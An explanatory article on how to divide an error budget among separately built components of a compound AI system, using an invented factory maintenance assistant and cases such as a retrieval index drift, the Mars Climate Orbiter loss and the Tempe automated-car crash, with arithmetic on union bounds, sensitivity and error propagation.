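# Dividing an error budget among separately built components of a compound AI system

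## What is a compound AI system, and what is an error budget for one?

A compound AI system produces its result through several interacting components, at least one of them an AI model. A simple example is an assistant that searches a company's documents, drafts a reply with a language model and then looks up an order in a database. A compound system's error budget is the largest rate or size of error that the whole system may have. Because the errors arise in the components, someone has to divide the budget among them. An allocation is the share assigned to one component, and a reserve is any share left unassigned.

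The components often come from different groups that measure errors in different ways, so dividing the budget takes more than simple arithmetic. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of a tool collection for AI agents, describes a chain in which tool providers, maintainers of APIs (the interfaces through which one program uses another), wrapper developers and agent developers each hold part of the information. Groups like these test their own parts and report the results in their own terms. The integrator, the team that assembles the components and is responsible for the whole system's errors, has to combine those reports into one total.

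### What the components do

*From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2025) traces the term "compound AI system" to a 2024 post from Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research, which described how better results in AI increasingly came from compound systems rather than from a language model on its own. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers often use the term interchangeably with "multi-agent system" or "language model pipeline".

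Lee and colleagues model a compound AI system as a directed graph. Each node is an operation, such as a model call or a search, and each arrow carries one node's output to another node's input. The active arrows can depend on the query and on what the system has produced so far. Two requests to the same system may therefore pass through different components, which complicates counting errors per component.

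A retriever finds the text that a request needs. In the usual design, as Chen and colleagues describe it, software cuts the documents into chunks and turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. It also turns the query into a vector and picks the chunks whose vectors are most similar to it. A language model then answers using those chunks, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. Li, Lee and colleagues (2023) point out in *TRAQ* that this can fail in two ways: the passage may be irrelevant, which is the retriever's error, or the model may give a wrong answer even though the passage was relevant.

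A planner chooses actions or writes out a sequence of them. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026), a robotics review, uses an older experiment as its running example. GPT-4 had to plan how to rearrange toy blocks, and 40 of its 100 first plans were valid. When a symbolic validator (an ordinary program that checks a plan against the rules of the task) returned the invalid plans for revision, the number of valid plans rose to 88. Samani and Atkeson treat 40% as an estimate of the planner's success rate and 88% as an estimate for the loop of planner and validator together.

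A tool wrapper is the code that connects an AI model to outside software. It converts the model's request into the form the software expects and returns the answer to the model. Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to tools, lists database queries, API calls and computations as typical uses.

A verifier checks what another component has produced and accepts or rejects it. It can accept bad output or reject good output, so an integrator needs to know both error rates. In the blocks experiment, GPT-4 also judged plans, and it accepted 38 of 45 invalid ones (84%) and rejected one of 55 valid ones (about 2%).

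### Three meanings of "error budget"

Frey's *Error Budgeting* defines an error budget as a tool for predicting and managing variability in an engineering system, and focuses mainly on robots and machine tools. The error to keep small in these machines is the distance between where a cutting tool or gripper is and where it should be. Slocum's *Deterministic Design of Machines using Error Budget Methods* (2017) divides a machine's total allowable error among its axes, and then among the parts of each axis. In his example, a wood router for a home workshop, the structure of each axis is allowed to bend by up to 10 microns.

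Operators of online services count failures instead. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter on how the company runs its services, gives the example of a system with 2.5 million requests a day and a target of 99.99% success. Up to 250 requests can fail each day without missing the target. The budget is the number of failed requests allowed within a period, and a team can use it up.

In statistics, an error budget is a probability fixed in advance, but what counts as an error varies, so two teams' 5% budgets can mean different things. Li and colleagues give the retriever one error budget and the language model another, and the two must add up to the error level the user has chosen. Their method returns a set of possible answers, so the budget limits the chance that the set omits the correct answer, which differs from the chance that a single answer is wrong. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed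 Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, divides a permitted error probability among statistical tests of changes that an agent proposes to itself, where an error is a wrong conclusion from a test.

Robotics and precision engineering use the distance meaning. Safety engineers, like people who run services, work with permitted rates of failure, but they set those rates before the system exists. Methods that attach a guarantee to an AI component use the probability meaning. A limit such as "at most 2% of requests may end in an error" is a probability while the system is being designed and becomes a count once it is running, with at most 200 errors allowed in 10,000 requests.

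### The arithmetic of failure

The basic quantity is the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a component or system fails on one request drawn from actual use. If a component fails on 20 of 500 test requests, the natural estimate is 4%. The requests need to reflect actual use because a component's failure probability can change with the operational profile, which is the mix of kinds of request that the deployed system receives. Suppose a retriever fails on 2% of routine questions and 12% of unusual ones. If one question in five is unusual, it fails on 4% of all requests. If two in five are unusual, the same software fails on 6%.

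A conditional probability is the chance of one event among only those cases where another event has happened. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, give a small example from a chain of models in which each model either answers a query or passes it on. One model answers 10 of 100 queries and gets two of them wrong. Its conditional error rate, the rate among the requests that it accepts, is 20%. Its risk contribution, the share of all requests that end in an error through it, is 2%. The errors are the same two errors, divided by 10 in one case and by 100 in the other:

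$$\text{risk contribution} = \underbrace{0.10}_{\text{share accepted}} \times \underbrace{0.20}_{\text{conditional error rate}} = 0.02.$$

In the chain that Sun and colleagues study, at most one model answers each query, so the models' risk contributions add up exactly to the chain's error rate, whereas the sum of their conditional error rates isn't useful.

Two failures are independent if one does not change the probability of the other. The probability of both is then the product of their separate probabilities, so components that fail independently on 4% and 3% of requests fail together on 0.12% of them. This calculation does not hold for a common-cause failure, in which several components fail through one shared source. If a retriever and a verifier both rely on the same outdated manual, they will tend to be wrong on the same requests.

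The union bound does without any assumption about dependence. Its rule is that the chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of the separate chances:

$$P(A \text{ or } B \text{ or } C) \le P(A) + P(B) + P(C).$$

If three parts of a system fail on 4%, 3% and 0.1% of requests, then 10,000 requests produce 400, 300 and 10 failures. If no two failures fall on the same request, 710 requests suffer at least one, or 7.1%. Any overlap lowers that figure, because a request on which two parts fail is counted twice in the sum but is only one bad request. If the parts fail independently, the exact chance that a request suffers at least one failure is 1 − 0.96 × 0.97 × 0.999, or about 6.97%. If all the smaller parts' failures fell on requests where the worst part also fails, it would be 4%. With rates this low, assuming independence lowers the total by only about 0.13 percentage points, so an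 integrator who cannot defend that assumption loses very little by using the sum instead. Li and colleagues also use addition to combine the retriever's budget with the language model's.

The sum of the component budgets also depends on interface conditions between the components. Each condition specifies what can be assumed about a component's input and what must be true of its output if that assumption holds. For example, the language model's budget applies only when the relevant passage is in its input, and the retriever's budget limits how often the passage is missing.

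Many AI components report a confidence with each output instead of a failure count. A component is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is observed to succeed. If a calibrated planner gives each of 100 plans a confidence of 0.97, about 97 of them should be right. If only 90 are, the planner is overconfident by seven percentage points, and an integrator who estimated its error rate from the stated confidence would have used 3% instead of 10%.

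Conformal prediction avoids the need to trust such numbers. It sets a threshold using held-out examples, which are cases with known answers that played no part in building the component. The threshold comes with a guaranteed average error rate on similar new cases. Each possible answer gets a score for how badly it fits the question. With 99 held-out examples and a permitted error of 10%, the threshold is the 90th smallest of the correct answers' scores. For a new case, the method keeps every answer that scores at or below the threshold, and the correct answer is among them with a probability of at least 90%. The guarantee holds even if the scores measure fit poorly, but the sets of answers then get larger and may become useless.

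### An invented example: the maintenance assistant

As an invented example, four teams build a maintenance assistant for a factory. When a technician describes a fault, the retriever searches the machine manuals for the right passage, and the planner, a language model, turns that passage into a work order. The tool wrapper fetches part numbers and service records from the plant's database. The verifier accepts or rejects the order before it goes out. The integrator has an error budget of 2%, meaning that at most 2 requests in 100 may end in a wrong work order.

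Each team sends the integrator one number.

| Component | What its team reports | Rate that the integrator reads from it |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever | Right passage found in 480 of 500 tests | 4% errors |
| Planner | Average self-stated confidence of 0.97 | 3% errors |
| Tool wrapper | 99.9% successful calls | 0.1% errors |
| Verifier | 90% of planted errors caught | 10% of errors missed |

In a naive calculation, the union bound implies that at most 4% + 3% + 0.1% = 7.1% of requests go wrong before the verifier. If the verifier misses one error in ten, 0.71% remain. That is about a third of the 2% budget, which apparently leaves 1.29 percentage points for a reserve. This result depends almost entirely on the verifier, since without it the sum is more than three times the budget. On these figures, the verifier would have to catch about 72% of the errors for the system to come in at exactly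 2%.

Every input to this sum can be challenged, first because its units differ from the budget's. The budget is a share of requests, but the retriever team counted test questions, the planner team averaged over plans, the tool team counted calls, and the verifier team counted planted errors.

The retriever's figure is at least a count of outcomes. But Samani and Atkeson caution that tests estimate reliability only for inputs like those in the test, and nobody in the invented factory has compared the 500 test questions with what technicians really ask. The planner's figure is an average of numbers that the model produced about its own plans, not a count of outcomes, so it supports the 3% estimate only if the planner is well calibrated.

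"Successful calls" is the hardest of the four to define. Under the Model Context Protocol, as its developer page *Errors* explains, a tool that fails (for example, because a record is missing) still returns a successful protocol-level result, with an error flag inside it. A team that counts successful protocol results would count that failure as a success. Some failures carry no flag. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) uses the term "silent API failure" for a response that is well formed and has the usual status code for success but contains a wrong number. Even a correct response doesn't guarantee a correct work order, because an agent may call the right tool and then ignore the result, as *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* notes.

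The verifier's team tested it by deliberately damaging good work orders and counting how many of them it rejected. The planner's own mistakes may look different from this damage. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) reports that, in tests on chains of arithmetic steps, a learned verifier's acceptance behaviour differed between a model's own wrong answers and answers the experimenters had corrupted. The 90% also leaves out the verifier's other error rate, the share of sound work orders it would reject, which the integrator does not know.

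## Why can a system fail when every component meets its own target?

Even if all four teams behind the invented maintenance assistant had measured perfectly, the assistant could still exceed its 2% budget. Each team chooses its own test inputs and definition of success, and a change elsewhere in the system can make either wrong. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, make the same point about AI agents: "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." Documented failures are more useful than the general statement because they show which assumption failed and which checks passed anyway.

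### Eleven days of wrong answers

*Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) opens with a retrieval-augmented generation pipeline that ran for eleven days before anyone noticed that its answers had got worse. Its F1 score had dropped from 0.82 to 0.59. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of returned material that is correct) with recall (the share of correct material that is returned). A rebuild of the search index had changed how the vectors were normalised, which shifted the similarity scores between queries and documents. As a result, 40% of the top results were irrelevant, and the language model used them to write fluent but wrong answers.

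The health checks covered response time, error rate and uptime, and they all passed because the retriever returned documents on time. But the language model depended on the retrieved text being mostly relevant, and no check tested that interface condition.

This case is best treated as an illustration, because it isn't clear that it happened. Paul and Nandy present it as a production case but give no operator, date or source, and they don't connect it to the 150 incident reports that they analyse. Their explanation is also incomplete. They say that cosine similarity shifted, but rescaling the vectors would not have changed it, because it ignores their length, so something else must have changed as well.

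A similar case does come from the company incidents in their collection. A scheduled job re-indexed the documents with a new embedding model (the model that turns text into vectors), while queries still went through the old one. Average similarity fell from 0.78 to 0.41, but the retriever still returned its usual number of documents, and nine days passed before a user's complaint led to an investigation. The operator is anonymous, so outsiders can't check this case either, but the mechanism is plausible.

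Paul and Nandy propose checks between the components to detect such failures. One requires the retrieved documents' average similarity to the query to be above 0.62, and another compares the answer with the retrieved text. They also propose "semantic validators", which test whether a tool's value is plausible and whether the answer addresses the question. When they injected faults into a six-component test system, the checks between components caught 73% of silent degradation, and the validators caught 81% of the errors that had passed format checks. Their slides for a workshop at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, mention "matched incident cohorts", but the paper reports only the test system and rules out any live trial. Both percentages therefore apply to faults that the experimenters designed. The invented verifier team's 90% has the same weakness.

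The similarity check would have caught the nine-day failure, because 0.41 is well below 0.62. Paul and Nandy give no similarity values for the eleven-day case, so it is unclear whether the check would have worked there. Comparing the answer with the retrieved text helps less, because an answer can be faithful to an irrelevant document.

An end-to-end budget would have caught the eleven-day failure only if somebody had graded live answers against it. If we treat the F1 scores as shares of correct answers, a daily sample of 50 would have contained about 41 correct answers before the rebuild and about 30 after it. Such a count typically varies by about three by chance, so the first day's sample would probably have revealed the problem.

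The same drift could go unnoticed in the invented assistant. If the other three figures hold, the system stays within 2% until the retriever misses the right passage on 16.9% of requests, because (16.9% + 3% + 0.1%) × 10% = 2%. The retriever team would keep reporting 4%, since its 500 tests date from before the rebuild.

### A file in the wrong units

The loss of NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter on 23 September 1999 involved no AI component, but it is far better documented than failures of compound AI systems. Lockheed Martin Astronautics built the spacecraft and ran its day-to-day operations, while the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) navigated it. From time to time the spacecraft fired its thrusters to take momentum out of its flywheels, and every firing slightly changed its path. A program on the ground calculated the push from each firing and wrote it to a file, which the navigators used to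 work out where the spacecraft was going.

The interface specification required the file to be in newton-seconds, but according to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the program wrote pound-seconds. One pound-second is about 4.45 newton-seconds, so the navigation software underestimated every push by that factor. The equivalent software on board the spacecraft used metric units and was correct. The investigators found no sign that anyone had run an end-to-end test of the ground software, the test most likely to expose the mismatch.

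The navigators also underestimated how often the thrusters would fire. The spacecraft's solar array was lopsided, so sunlight steadily built up momentum, and the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times more often than expected. The original plan was to flip the spacecraft daily to cancel this effect, but systems engineers dropped this step. The navigators did not hear about the decision or its consequences.

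Format errors kept the navigators from using the files for the first four months. They began using them in April 1999, and within a week the files looked wrong. But the navigators could measure speed only along the line between the spacecraft and Earth, and most of the thrust was at right angles to that line. Different ways of calculating the orbit gave different results, and nobody resolved the discrepancy. The team discussed it by email instead of using the project's formal system for reporting problems.

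The spacecraft was meant to pass 226 km above Mars at its closest point and could survive down to about 80 km, which left 146 km for error. During the last week, the navigators' estimate of the closest altitude dropped to between 150 and 170 km, and an hour before arrival it was as low as 110 km. The altitude reconstructed afterward was 57 km.

Dividing those 146 km among the components would not have prevented the loss, because a team checking its share against the faulty file would have found nothing wrong. A simple limit on the total would also have failed, since even the last estimate was 30 km above the survivable minimum. The useful signal was the estimate's movement of more than 100 km in eight days. A budget for navigation error could have made that movement trigger a decision, if the project had agreed in advance what to do when the budget ran out.

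The Mars Climate Orbiter project had a contingency manoeuvre to raise the orbit, but nobody had finished the analysis, tests or procedures for it, or set criteria for using it. The team discussed the manoeuvre shortly before arrival but didn't carry it out. In its early statement on the loss, published in SpaceRef's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, NASA blamed the checks that should have caught the error rather than the error itself.

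### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

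| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

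The path-prediction software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever the classifier changed the object's label, so it never detected that the pedestrian was steadily crossing the road. A predictor built this way needs stable labels, which an accuracy target for the classifier would not necessarily ensure. Uber's designers had also not allowed for jaywalking pedestrians, although the company's operators reported encountering them occasionally.

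By 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding her would have required braking harder than the system's limit of 7 metres per second squared. Uber's designers had worried about false alarms, so in such an emergency the system delayed braking for one second. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard or the human operator time to take over, but the system didn't alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the car still couldn't avoid a crash within the braking limit, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown instead of braking as hard as it could.

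The operator had been looking down for most of the last six seconds. She took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, with the car at 39 mph. The NTSB said the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and ineffective oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and there was no rule for which system's braking commands took priority. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the factory braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variants and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes how, after the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked out a priority rule with Volvo, so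 the two systems could have run together.

A budget for crashes per trip would have given little warning. Uber's fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times, but even 50,000 independent trips without a fatal crash can only rule out, with 95% confidence, rates above roughly 1 in 17,000. Dividing the budget would have been more useful, because someone would have had to assign a failure rate to the human operator, which Uber could have estimated using video from inside its cars. On this trip, the operator was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. One trip by one person is a poor sample, but it would be hard to defend an allocation that assumed she would catch 99% of emergencies.

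### Counts from multi-agent systems

An integrator can't learn from single cases how common each kind of failure is. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) tried to count them, using 1,642 traces (records of complete runs) from seven multi-agent frameworks. Human experts developed a list of 14 failure modes, called MAST. On a set of 15 traces, the annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. To label traces at scale, the team used OpenAI's o1 model, which agreed with human annotators with a kappa of 0.77.

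Specification and system design problems, such as ignoring the task's instructions or repeating steps, made up 44.2% of the failures. Coordination problems between agents made up 32.3%, and weak or missing verification 23.5%. On a subset of 210 traces, the shares were 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3%, in the same order, but the coordination share was almost five percentage points higher.

These percentages can't serve as allocations because they describe only how failures divide among causes. A system that fails on 1% of requests could have the same division as one that fails on 60%. The percentages are also old, since the traces came from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have long since overtaken.

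Newer counts mostly use other categories or cover other kinds of system. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applies the MAST list to failed runs of agents that can consult a stronger model, and finds mainly ignored input from another agent and incorrect verification. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), 63% of the failure episodes collected from GitHub belong to types with no counterpart in MAST. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) is closer to the problem of separate teams, since its agents act for different people or organisations and keep their information private. Some of their failures can't occur in a system with a shared workspace, and some MAST failures, such as losing the shared conversation history, don't arise among these agents.

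The mix of failures also varies a lot between systems. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) compares three. Incorrect code accounts for 48% of failures in one and 46% in another, but for none in the third, where nearly all failures come from missing a critical trace or querying the wrong metrics. An integrator who copied the budget shares from someone else's system could easily give most of the budget to the wrong components.

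Unlike most failure studies, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) also looked at successes. The researchers ran 7,300 debates in which several open-weight models discussed a question over multiple rounds, and analysed 3,211 that ended with a wrong answer. In 94.9% of these, the agents failed to recover from a mistake, and 83.4% had a problem in how the group reached its decision. But 91.2% of a sample of 500 successful debates also contained at least one error.

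Reasoning errors were equally common in failed and successful debates, at 35%. A wrong framing of the question persisted through the debate in 60% of failures and only 8% of successes. In these debates, the rate of individual reasoning mistakes was therefore a poor predictor of whether the final answer would be right. The numbers won't carry over directly to something like the maintenance assistant, which is a chain of specialised components rather than a debate among agents working on the same question.

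### Four kinds of failure, and how far they generalise

The three main cases involve four kinds of failure, and each case has more than one.

| Kind | What goes wrong | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatched meaning | Two components interpret the same data differently | Pound-seconds read as newton-seconds; queries and documents turned into vectors by different models |
| Changed input distribution | A component receives inputs unlike those its builders planned for | Irrelevant text reaching the language model; thruster firings 10 to 14 times more frequent than expected |
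| Missing responsibility | Nobody has the job of checking or acting on a problem between components | Conflicting orbit estimates that nobody resolved; no check on the relevance of retrieved text |
| Untested fallback | The last line of defence doesn't work when needed | The unprepared Mars manoeuvre; the distracted operator in Tempe |

These causes call for different remedies. Mismatched meaning and changed inputs make a component's reported error rate wrong for the assembled system, so the integrator has to measure it again with real inputs passing between the real components. Missing responsibility is an organisational gap, and better measurement doesn't help if nobody has to act on the result. A fallback needs its own failure rate, measured under the conditions that trigger it. It can also add errors. In a study of hazard statements, discussed later, a fallback caused a voting system's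 only failure.

Three cases chosen because they went wrong can't show how often any of this happens. Investigators who start from an accident will find poor communication and skipped tests, but successful projects may have plenty of both. NASA's investigators noted that JPL had navigated spacecraft between planets successfully for 30 years. Larger collections have a selection problem too. Paul and Nandy conclude in their slides that compound systems fail "at boundaries between components, not within them", but that conclusion was partly built into their method, because they included only systems with at least two interacting components and looked for a failing boundary in every incident they coded.

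The cases support only the claim that a system can fail badly while every component check passes. That possibility justifies testing the connections between components and rehearsing the fallbacks. The integrator can't use the cases to decide how much of a 2% budget to set aside for such failures. That decision requires counts from the system's own requests, including the successful ones.

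## How does an error in one component change the errors of the next?

A component can mask an error in its input, pass it on, amplify it or turn it into a different error. Suppose the retriever in the invented maintenance assistant returns the manual page for the wrong pump. If both pumps need the same repair, the planner's work order is still correct, so the error is masked. The planner passes the error on if it copies one wrong torque setting, and amplifies it if it builds the whole repair around a part that this pump doesn't have. It may also ignore the page and make up a procedure, which turns a retrieval error into a fabrication.

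The last case makes it hard to tell which team's budget an error belongs to. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model trace 95 failed multi-agent runs back to their first fault. In 44 of them a check had wrongly approved something, but the faults behind those approvals included 16 wrong decisions, 16 fabrications and six corrupted handoffs between agents. An integrator who looked only at the wrong approvals would have counted all 44 failures against the verifier's budget.

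### A better retriever can make the system worse

For a retriever followed by a planner, the chain rule of probability splits the wrong results into those that follow a miss and those that follow a hit:

$$P(\text{wrong}) = P(\text{miss})\,P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{miss}) + P(\text{hit})\,P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{hit}).$$

Suppose the retriever in the example misses the right passage on 4% of requests, and the planner is wrong 60% of the time after a miss and 3% of the time after a hit. Then 0.04 × 0.60 + 0.96 × 0.03 = 5.28% of the work orders are wrong before verification. The union bound gave 7% for the same two components. Most of the difference comes from the 40% of misses after which the planner still produces a correct work order.

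Suppose the retriever team installs a stronger search model that halves the retriever's misses. The new model's results all resemble the question more closely, so the irrelevant ones mislead the planner more often.

| | Old retriever | New retriever |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever misses | 4% | 2% |
| Planner wrong after a miss | 60% | 90% |
| Planner wrong after a hit | 3% | 5% |
| Wrong work orders | 5.28% | 6.7% |

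The rise from 3% to 5% causes most of the added errors because it applies to 98% of requests. Neither team would see it, because the retriever team would report 2% and the planner team, still using its old test inputs, would report 3%. These add up to 5%, which is less than the true error rate. The union bound still holds, but only if the planner's error rate is measured on the new retriever's output.

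These numbers are invented, but there is evidence for the mechanism. *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu et al., 2025) gave language models a question with an irrelevant passage, told them to decline if the passage didn't contain the answer, and measured how likely each model was to answer anyway. Irrelevant passages were more distracting when they came from stronger retrievers or ranked nearer the top of the results. Adding a reranker, a second model that reorders the results, raised the average distracting effect among the top few. The more distracting passages also did more harm when the right passage was in the prompt, so both of the planner's conditional error rates could plausibly rise. But the paper didn't show that this harm outweighs the benefit of finding the right passage more often, and newer models than the ones it tested may be harder to mislead.

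In at least one kind of system, improving one component can make the whole system perform worse. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) found that improving one machine-learning model could worsen the models that depended on it, even after those models were retrained. Their experiments included a system that detects cars and pedestrians from stereo images, but they don't show how common the problem is in systems built on language models.

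A partial gain may be more typical. In *Scaling Laws for Compound AI Systems*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Johari (2026) used more computation for retrieval on three question-answering and search datasets. Some runs gave the reranker more candidate passages, and others searched with several rewordings of the query. The retrieval gains carried over only partly to the answers, and the quality scores a language model gave those answers changed erratically. Within retrieval, the effect of adding candidates also depended on the reranker that received them. One reranker got worse with many candidates, while another kept improving. Halving the retrieval misses therefore may not halve the errors they cause.

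### Sensitivity

The sensitivity of a system to a component is the change in the system's error per unit change in that component's error. With the old retriever, and with the planner's two conditional rates held fixed, the sensitivity to misses is

$$P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{miss}) - P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{hit}) = 0.60 - 0.03 = 0.57.$$

Reducing the miss rate by one percentage point should therefore reduce system error by 0.57 points. Reducing the planner's error rate after a hit by one point would reduce system error by 0.96 points, because 96% of requests are hits.

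The budget limits the system's error, but each team controls only its own component's error, so allocations should follow these numbers. It takes about 1.75 percentage points of extra misses to raise system error by one point, but only 1.04 points of extra planner errors after a hit. If both teams could remove a point of their own error at the same cost, the integrator should fund the planner team's work first.

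The formula fails when a change to one component alters the next one's conditional rates. It predicts that the new retriever would lower system error by 1.14 percentage points, but in the example the error rises by 1.42. To discover this, the integrator has to install the new retriever, run real requests through the assembled system and grade the work orders. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5.28% to 6.7% at the usual 5% significance level would require grading about 4,400 requests per version. Running both versions on the same requests would usually reduce that number, but the retriever team's 500 test questions would probably still be too few.

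Logs of ordinary use can't replace this test, because the retriever tends to miss on difficult requests, which the planner might get wrong even with the right passage. The integrator can check whether it does by inserting the right passage by hand wherever the old retriever missed. If the planner still got 20% of those requests wrong, a perfect retriever would leave 3.68% of all work orders wrong instead of 3%, and the sensitivity to misses would be 0.40 instead of 0.57.

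*SETA* (2026) describes a method for perturbing a system's inputs and tracing the deviations through its components. It warns that a limited set of perturbations can misrepresent a component's influence.

### Measurements from two production systems

In *QUIVER*, Nilayam and Nayak (2026) measured how changes spread through two conversational systems used by businesses. In System P, a rewriter turns the user's message into search queries, a discovery stage retrieves documents, a planner chooses actions in a loop of up to five rounds, and a composer writes the reply. In System Q, a fast and a slow language model both process the message. The request then takes either a short path or a longer one through search, a reranker and a generator.

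They perturbed only System P. They swapped the rewriter's prompt for other versions, flipped labels such as "small talk", or forced the check for sufficient context to answer yes. Then they re-ran everything downstream with the other inputs unchanged and measured how much the output of each component had changed. For labels, they recorded whether the label changed; for sets of documents, how little the old and new sets overlapped; and for text, the distance between the old and new embeddings.

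They define sensitivity as the average ratio of the downstream change to the upstream change. The connection amplifies changes if the ratio is above 1 and dampens them if it is below 1. For System P, they estimated these ratios from 1,500 unperturbed runs, three for each of 500 requests, because the components' outputs vary even on identical input.

Four of the six connections in System P damped changes. Between the rewriter and discovery, the average ratio was 1.13, but the median was 0.65. Most changes shrank, but a minority grew, some about sevenfold, for instance when changing one word in a query retrieved different documents. Later components damped much of the change, and the rewriter's overall ratio to the final reply was 0.37. An integrator who looked only at the 1.13 average would have missed both the rare large changes and the later damping.

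Changes could also send a request down another path. Swapping the rewriter's prompt did so in 37.5% of comparisons, compared with 12.9% when the same request was repeated without changes. This difference probably overstates the effect on typical traffic, because the perturbed requests came from a set of 115 chosen for being close to a tipping point, and the new prompts changed the rewriter's output substantially.

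System Q amplified changes much more. Across 24,693 pairs of runs with the same input, the average ratio of downstream to upstream change was 9.0 from the fast language model to the reranker, but only 0.34 from the reranker to the generator. The 9.0 needs caution because an average of ratios gives a lot of weight to pairs in which the upstream output barely moved, and because it includes any variation that the reranker produced by itself. The average change was only three times as large at the reranker (0.54) as at the fast model (0.18).

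The follow-up is better evidence. The reranker varied more than any other component and had little effect on the generator, so the team tried removing it. Quality did not fall, and the generator's output improved and became more consistent, although Nilayam and Nayak give no figures for the improvement. Testing the quality of the reranker by itself could not have shown that the system worked better without it.

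These ratios measure change, not error, so they can't go straight into an error budget. Two differently worded replies can both be right, while one wrong digit in a part number barely changes the text but ruins the work order. The ratios can help decide where to run the more demanding test with graded results. Nilayam and Nayak also derive a "drift budget" for each connection, which is how much the upstream output can change before the next component leaves its normal range of variation and needs retesting.

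### Retries, replanning and long runs

A component that runs in a loop has several chances to fail on one request. If each of *N* steps is right with probability *p*, independently, and nothing corrects a mistake, the whole run is right with probability *p*^*N*. At 99% per step, that probability falls below one half at 69 steps. A 2% error budget spread over ten such steps leaves about 0.2% for each.

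Retrying and replanning add steps, but they can also repair mistakes. If the planner's attempts failed independently 3% of the time and the system always detected failures correctly, a second attempt would cut failures to 0.09%. But a retry that starts from the same wrong passage is not independent of the first attempt. In 34 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the agents responded to a problem, usually by retrying or replanning, but no response fully removed the fault. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the false assumption behind it. The sample contains only failed runs, so it can't show how often retries succeed.

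Retries can also repeat an action that has already worked. Wang and colleagues cite the benchmark UndoBench, in which simply retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the action in 53% of trials. In the invented factory, a duplicated action would send two technicians to the same fault.

The formula also assumes that one mistake doesn't make another more likely, but the evidence is against this. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 agent runs. In software engineering, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Some of that gap must come from difficult tasks, which produce many errors whether or not one causes the next.

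Whatever its cause, clustering matters for the budget because it makes the average error rate per step a poor guide to how many requests go wrong. If each step's risk depended only on the step before it, the software figures would imply that about 4.8% of steps are wrong in the long run. If errors occurred independently at that rate, 25% of 28-step runs would have no mistakes, compared with 43% when errors cluster.

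The best causal evidence comes from experiments that insert errors into a model's history. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running sum of numbers looked up in a dictionary, and replaced the models' earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose. Larger models were just as vulnerable, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The task needs no planning and has few ways to go wrong, so reasoning may not protect real agents in the same way.

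An early mistake can also ruin a run in which every later step is correct. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had a small Qwen3 model count records without reasoning first, and changed one of the model's written counts to be ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept adding one to the wrong number. When each later message included the true count, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps. A system that re-reads the plant's database before each step could limit inherited errors in the same way.

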